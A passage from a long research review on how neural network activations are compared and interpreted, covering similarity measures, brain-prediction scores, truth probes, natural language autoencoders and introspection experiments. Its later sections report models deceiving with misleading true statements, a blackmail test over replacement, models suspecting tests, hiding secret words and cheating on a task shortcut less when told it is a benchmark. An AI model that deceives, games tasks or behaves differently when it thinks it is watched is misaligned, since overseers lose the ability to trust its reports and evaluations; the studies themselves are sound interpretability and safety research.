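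Braun and his co-authors described every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy while its activation vectors formed the outline of an elephant.

The training data determine the distances between hidden activations only if the network also minimizes certain quantities, such as the combined squared size of its hidden activations and output weights. The arrangement of the activations is then fixed up to rotation and reflection, and the distances reflect the task.

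They also asked what might push a network towards such a solution. They found that having to cope with noise in the weights does, but having to do well on new data or cope with noisy inputs doesn't. In network A, for example, if an error changes the output weight on h₂ from 0 to 0.1, the output shifts by 1 whenever x₂ is 1. If h₂ were always 0, the same error would have no effect.

Braun and colleagues studied a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They changed its activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, and the network still predicted the same label for every training image.

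The researchers constructed these arrangements deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces them. Before the changes, the digit network's activations reflected the task. Training often favours solutions with small weights, which may be one reason separately trained networks tend to look alike.

### Features with unequal shares

Ordinary training can still give features very unequal shares of a layer's activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was a copy of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly and computed each answer as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer.

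The researchers calculated how much of the variance in the layer's activations could be predicted from each feature's value alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, puts the figure at over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. A plot of the activations along their two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters, which depended entirely on the easy feature.

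One reason for the gap was that the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap. Another reason was that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another, so no single pattern captures all of the relevant activity. Allowing for both factors eliminated the gap in a wider set of hard features.

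The easy and hard features took up unequal shares of the variance in activations, which made the results of representational similarity analysis (RSA) misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another test, networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

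The similarity to the easy-only networks is partly correct, since the networks do share that computation, but they don't share all of their computation. Lampinen and colleagues found broadly similar biases in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or even reversed these biases.

Intervening on the activations doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually use the same kinds of analysis to choose what to change. They could confirm that a network uses the easy feature and never think to test for the hard one.

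Lampinen and colleagues also mention homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each encrypted state corresponds to a step of the original calculation, but only someone with the key can read it. The method is too slow for many practical uses, but it proves that a system can compute with information that has no simple readable format.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

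*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs look identical. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it at every position draws a picture of a skull. A hidden unit's activations across all positions also form a picture, which makes it easy to see what each unit contributes.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variants at a time. The site set no target, and the skull emerged from a long series of choices. The researchers then trained a second network with the same layered architecture to reproduce the skull, using gradient descent from random weights.

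In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, with no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the mouth or close an eye, but in the trained network it distorts the whole picture.

The trained network might have contained the same features along directions that no single unit matched. To check, the researchers looked at the directions of greatest variation and changed many weights at once in random combinations. The trained network still looked disordered and the bred one still produced meaningful variations, so the difference between the two networks isn't just a rotation.

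Either network can produce the picture of the skull, but the difference between them matters when the weights change, as they do in further training. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same kind of disorder, but their evidence is thin. For example, they report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong, a mistake that could have many causes. Their detailed comparisons cover only three pictures.

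### Predicting the brain

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognize objects could predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The network predicted these responses better than one trained directly on neural responses did, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). This raised the hope that better image recognition would automatically produce better models of the brain.

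Brain-Score, an online leaderboard, made such comparisons routine. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the test for IT cortex. It uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes. A linear regression learns to predict the recordings from a network's activations for 90% of the images, and its score is the correlation between predictions and recordings for the other 10%. The test repeats this ten times and divides the result by the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

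Linsley and colleagues found that the early trend held only until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variation in IT neurons' responses. Beyond it, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people on one version of ImageNet, predicted them no better than a network from 2019.

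Newer networks may rely on parts of an image that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to use the parts that people consider important improved their predictions of neural activity in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, which supports this hypothesis.

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that scores levelled off. They fitted a curve for the average score across brain areas:

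S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the number of operations used in training, in units of 10¹³. The curve gives a score of 0.35 for 10¹⁷ operations, 0.42 for 10¹⁹ and 0.45 for 10²¹, and it never exceeds 0.48. A separate score for how closely the networks' mistakes resembled those of primates kept rising.

The newest results, from November 2026, extend this to eight datasets of monkey recordings and human brain scans. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) again tested more than 600 networks, and the scores levelled off on every dataset. Average scores kept rising with network accuracy rather than declining, although the gains were small at the top. An average over many brain areas could hide a decline in IT cortex, so the two findings may be compatible.

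Training a network partly on brain data raised its score only slightly. One network's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its object-recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The number of images used to fit the regression affected scores the most, so a score depends heavily on the dataset as well as the network.

Larger networks may still predict brain activity better than smaller ones in the same family. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that larger versions of DINOv3, a network trained without labels, predicted activity in higher-level brain regions more accurately.

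High scores also don't distinguish well between networks. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. With linear regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. Networks with very different designs and training often had nearly the same score.

They proposed a stricter test that looks at several brain regions together. Activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, is more similar to activity in some regions than in others, and this pattern is consistent from person to person. A network layer that works like V1 should have the same pattern. On this test, every network, including those with the best ordinary scores, matched human brains less closely than human brains matched each other. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) similarly found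 that a good overall score can hide which parts of the brain's response a network fails to predict.

Even the similarity between people's brains is an imperfect standard for judging a model. Two brains might compute the same hard feature in activity patterns that don't predict each other, as the networks trained on hard tasks did. A model could then predict one brain as well as another brain does while missing that feature. A network that predicts brain activity is useful for planning experiments, but Gokce and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction alone doesn't establish that the network uses the same mechanism as the brain.

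### Whether networks are converging

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, they converge on a shared representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that the networks are approaching a common statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to.

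Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can get higher scores just because they are larger, for two reasons:

- **Width.** With a limited number of inputs, unrelated units covary by chance. For two layers of d independent units with equal variance, tested on n inputs, CKA comes to roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.5 for layers of 1,000.
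- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

Their correction is to shuffle one network's responses so that they no longer match the inputs, then recalculate the score, and to repeat this many times. The original score counts as similarity only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. If the original score was the highest over all pairs of layers, each shuffled score is also the highest over all pairs after that shuffle.

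After this correction, the rise in CKA with network size largely disappeared. But larger networks still had more similar sets of nearest neighbours for each input. The usual measure finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates the fraction they share. The fraction expected by chance is only k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs. The distances to the neighbours did not become more similar with network size. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

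*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in more than whether they look at near or distant points. Neighbour lists record only which inputs are closest, while CKA also depends on the sizes of the differences. Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the rise in CKA. They consider the question of global convergence still open.

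*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The similarity between trained models was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. Because untrained models scored higher, a CKA of about 0.6 isn't evidence that training made models more alike. The trained models may still have learned some of the same things, since untrained networks may be similar for other reasons.

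Two networks can also have matching nearest neighbours without computing the same thing. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in network A as in network C, although one network outputs x₁ and the other x₂. A and B always give the same output, but no input has the same nearest neighbour in both, because the nearest neighbour differs from the input in x₁ for A and in x₂ for B.

Networks could converge without sharing a model of reality. They might mainly share the easiest features, which dominate similarity scores, or training might favour similar, efficient solutions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, but argues that the observed similarity doesn't justify the further inference to a single underlying reality.

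### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Researchers run the early layers of one network, pass the result through a simple trainable layer, and feed it into the later layers of the other. Both original networks stay unchanged. The stitching penalty is:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplied the later layers

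Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Bansal and colleagues used it on image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and it raised the error by no more than 3 percentage points. When they stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, the error rose by at most 5 points, although the CKA between the networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

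Stitching ignores activity that the later layers don't use. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but the connecting layer can discard those units. Stitching can also show that one network's activations are better than another's for a task. For example, stitching early layers trained on more data into a weaker network improved its performance.

The connecting layer must be simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and performance dropped sharply, especially in later layers.

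A low stitching penalty in one direction doesn't establish that two networks work alike. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that the stitched network may give the right answers even though the two original networks treat different sets of inputs as equivalent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* requires successful stitching in both directions, because one layer might contain everything the other needs and much more.

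Stitching handles networks A and B correctly, because the connecting layer only has to rescale the two units and the penalty is 0 in both directions. But the penalty is also 0 in both directions for A and C, which have identical hidden units. C's later layers can read x₂ from A's activations, even though A never uses it. Stitching therefore tests whether the receiving network can use the activations, which the network that produced them may use differently or not at all. Ablating h₂ distinguishes A from C, since with h₂ set to 0, A still outputs x₁ correctly, while C outputs 0 for every input.

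## Whether activations show what a model believes or intends

Researchers say that language models believe or intend things, and their evidence is often an activation. A safety audit, for example, might report that a model knew its answer was wrong, planned a rhyme in advance or suspected a test. Ablation can show that network C uses h₂ and network A doesn't, but nobody would say that either network believes anything.

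A model can encode a claim without believing it. To continue a text that contains "Rome is the name of a country", the model has to encode that statement whether or not it treats it as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks more specifically for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. An intention also has to come before the action it helps cause.

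Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how the system does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so, as it might help a model predict text.

The usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well for language models. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one would win them a dollar. But a language model can't receive a dollar, and the prospect of one may not affect its choice. If asked directly, it may only give the kind of answer its training rewarded. However, researchers can examine all of its activations.

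### Truth probes

A truth probe is a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers:

1. Collect statements whose truth is settled and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activation vector at its last token, usually in a late layer. Only the last token has received information from the whole statement.
3. Train the probe to turn that vector into a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
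4. Test it on statements about a topic left out of training.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built such probes in 2023 from 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt them for the 60-layer LLaMA 30B and added 10,000 statements about capitals. The probes were right 69% to 97% of the time on topics left out of training.

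They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes in the last column were trained on both the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but they still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature other than truth that correlates with it in simple sentences.

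Scores below 50% show that the errors were systematic. A small example shows how this can happen even if a model does encode truth. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that two numbers in the activations are:

a = t

b = 2 × t × n

| Statement | a | b | a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | 1 | 2 | 5 |
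| Ordinary, false | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The direction that best separates ordinary true statements from false ones is a + 2b, but it misclassifies every negated statement. Using a alone classifies all four cases correctly, but training a probe won't favor a unless the training data include enough negations. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were trained on about 16,000 ordinary statements and only 550 negated ones.

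Researchers later found roughly this arrangement in real language models. A classifier that took it into account distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95%. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed activations along a truth direction and got models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, not just that the information is in a usable format.

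### Four standards for belief

Even a probe that copes with negation might be detecting something other than truth. The labelled statements have to be uncontroversial, and on uncontroversial statements, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

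- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise they can't help to explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence.** If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Rewording shouldn't matter either, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same answer.
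- **Uniformity.** The same decoding should work for cities, numbers and people. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic would fail.
- **Use.** The representation should guide what the model writes.

Researchers had already tried relying on one standard at a time. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe for accuracy, and it failed on negations. Collin Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence, looking for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Their method needs no labels, because coherence can be checked without knowing which of the two is true. But a feature that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent, so the method could find that feature instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too.

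Popular misconceptions would be a good test because truth and common opinion differ on them, although the model might believe the misconception. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers must start with subjects on which they expect the model to have true beliefs, much as someone learning an unknown language assumes its speakers are right about whether it is raining. Only then can researchers look for beliefs that are consistently false.

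When a truth probe marks a model's assertion as false, the model may be lying. But such disagreements mostly occur where the probe or the model is uncertain, so many of them can be explained without supposing that the model lied. Activation-based lie detectors get better as models become more capable, at least when a prompt tells the model to lie. However, their accuracy dropped sharply in tests on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie.

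A model can also deceive without lying. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably misled people with statements that weren't false. For instance, a model asked whether a file is safe might say that it ran the backup yesterday but omit that the backup failed. A probe that detects only whether a statement is true would miss this kind of deception.

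### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question its designer thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't need a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. It works as follows:

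1. The researchers run text through the target model and record the residual stream h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation z, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

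The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The trained reconstructors scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer's output is a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for explanations that allow a better reconstruction.

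Both models start as copies of the target model, but they produced nonsense when the researchers trained them on reconstruction straight away. The researchers therefore trained them first on summaries of the text before each token, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. This may bias the explanations, as the researchers acknowledge, and is one reason not to treat their psychological wording as evidence.

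The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable or true, and the two models could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words probably carries most of the information.

A description can also identify an activation without explaining it, as a catalogue number identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction with one activation and doesn't require the explanation to rule out other accounts of that activation. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstruction is also a different kind of state from the original, because it comes from a model that has just read a description inside a fixed prompt.

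On the information view, a good reconstruction shows that the text retains much of the information in the activation. It is weaker evidence on the usable-format view, because the verbalizer is an entire language model and can extract far more than a single layer can. It provides no evidence about whether the model uses the information, since testing that requires changing the activation.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

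Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and backed up the readings with other evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that the training data paired some translated prompts with untranslated answers, and then found such examples.

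In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. They referred to deception only at the token where the model reported its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features also found the precomputed answer and showed that it had more influence than the tool's result.

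The researchers tested for a plan more directly with a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation so that it described a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to change the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig) / ‖ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig‖

When the strength of the change, α, was high enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The activation came before the word and affected which word the model produced, so it meets the basic conditions for an intention. But the change worked only about half the time, and completely replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6.

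The added vector might also have favoured the word "mouse" without affecting a plan. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector, the model gave more odd numbers than when they added a random vector, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

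### Unspoken suspicion of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

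Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly check whether the model suspected it was being tested, so they made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as positive if any explanation referred to a test.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests against ordinary use | More than 5% of transcripts were positive on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of ordinary coding sessions |
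| Adding or subtracting a direction for "undergoing testing" | Positive readings rose and fell as expected on all six tests |
| Making the prompts more realistic | Positive readings were equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The 4% also looks like a fair baseline, since it is two conversations out of 50, both about designing tests. A low false-alarm rate matters a lot with this method of counting, because if 1% of explanations referred to a test by mistake, independently of one another, about 40% of transcripts would count as positive.

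The readings can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, they showed it less often than the model stated it in words, perhaps because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. The researchers say the percentages are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

The three comparisons don't provide equally good evidence. The second shows that the verbalizer can detect a direction the researchers added, which is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the direction was active before they added it. The first and third depend on what counts as suspicion. One explanation that the researchers counted as positive described a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). But a student can recognize an exam question in a textbook without believing they are taking an exam. Some of the readings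 may therefore show only that the model recognized a format, not that it believed it was being tested.

### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

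Researchers can make these checks by comparing the explanation with the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects this way. The verbalizer's output could also include its own inferences as if the activation encoded them. It may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model.

Models trained to conceal a secret word provide a better check. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four base models, each with three versions trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers were trained only on the base models' activations, but their explanations named the right word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The three versions of each model received the same text, so the word can't have come from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural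 Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the secret word for most such models, by explaining the difference between a trained model's activations and those of the original model.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could infer facts about writers, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use when asked directly. That information would count as represented on the usable-format view but not on the use view, at least for that task. Alternatively, the verbalizer may have done some of the inference.

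### Asking about a planted state

If a model says that it is thinking about the sea, nobody can normally check. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared online in 2025, solves this problem by putting a known pattern into the activations and then asking the model about it. The steps are:

1. Record the activations as the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
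2. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, says that there is an injected thought and names the concept correctly. The model also has to report the injection before it writes the word, so that it can't simply infer the concept from its own answer.

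At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Most failures were simple denials. In one of them, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey considered several more mundane explanations for the model's claims to notice injected thoughts. The vectors didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they don't simply make the model say yes to everything. The model also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. This is evidence against the idea that it claims to notice a thought just to get a chance to talk about the concept. Random vectors worked less well,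 and the model noticed only 9 out of 100 even at a much greater strength.

In a related experiment on intention, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with the unrelated word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations when it judges what it intended, and that changing those activations can make its judgment wrong.

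On the use view, a correct report is good evidence that later layers used the injected pattern. But "bread" is a topic, not a claim, so the experiment doesn't give the model a belief. The injection may also create a state that no ordinary text would produce. Lindsey doesn't claim that the results show subjective experience, and leaves open whether the model forms a separate representation of its own state, such as "a thought about bread", before reporting it.

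### Later replications

Several groups have since repeated the experiment on models with public weights. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traced the ability mainly to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing the directions that make a model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore deny detecting an injected thought because they were trained to avoid talking about themselves. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on the task. The model then correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept that was not in this training.

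Other results suggest that models often detect a disturbance without identifying it. In some large open models, wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came sooner than correct guesses. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that apparent introspection in open models may just be distorted output.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models couldn't reliably tell activation injections from unusual changes to the input. A general ability to detect anomalies would explain this without any special access to internal states. The researchers also re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the task didn't require introspection.

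In *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), Shiller reported on reruns of these experiments across a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most promising candidates for introspection are private models that outsiders can't test this way. Shiller argues that researchers with access should now show that those models are different.

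These doubts apply mainly to whether a model monitors itself. A model that first reports only that something is unusual, and then names the right concept, has still used the injected information. Anthropic reports that Claude can describe the patterns found by the J-lens more readily than the rest of its activations, so the information a model can report may be only a small part of the information it uses.

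### What a reading adds to behaviour

Suppose two models both decline to blackmail an engineer in a test, but only one suspects it is being tested. The refusal is better evidence of how the unsuspecting model would behave outside the test. A reliable reading of the activations would show which model was suspicious, information that the transcripts don't contain.

Changing the situation can sometimes reveal the same thing without access to activations. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line at the start of the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but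 it shows directly that telling a model about a test can change what it does.

It doesn't show what Fable 5.2 suspected in the runs without the extra line. Researchers could ask the model afterwards, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might lead it to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly. Reading the activations during the run avoids both problems, but the verbalizer used to read them sometimes invents things.

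Activations and behavior work best together as evidence. If the activations suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can weaken that activation pattern and see whether the model cheats more, while checking that its other abilities stay the same. If it cheats more and its other abilities don't change, "suspects" is a reasonable description of what the pattern does. If weakening the pattern doesn't change the model's behavior across many such experiments, the pattern may only encode that the prompt looks like a benchmark.
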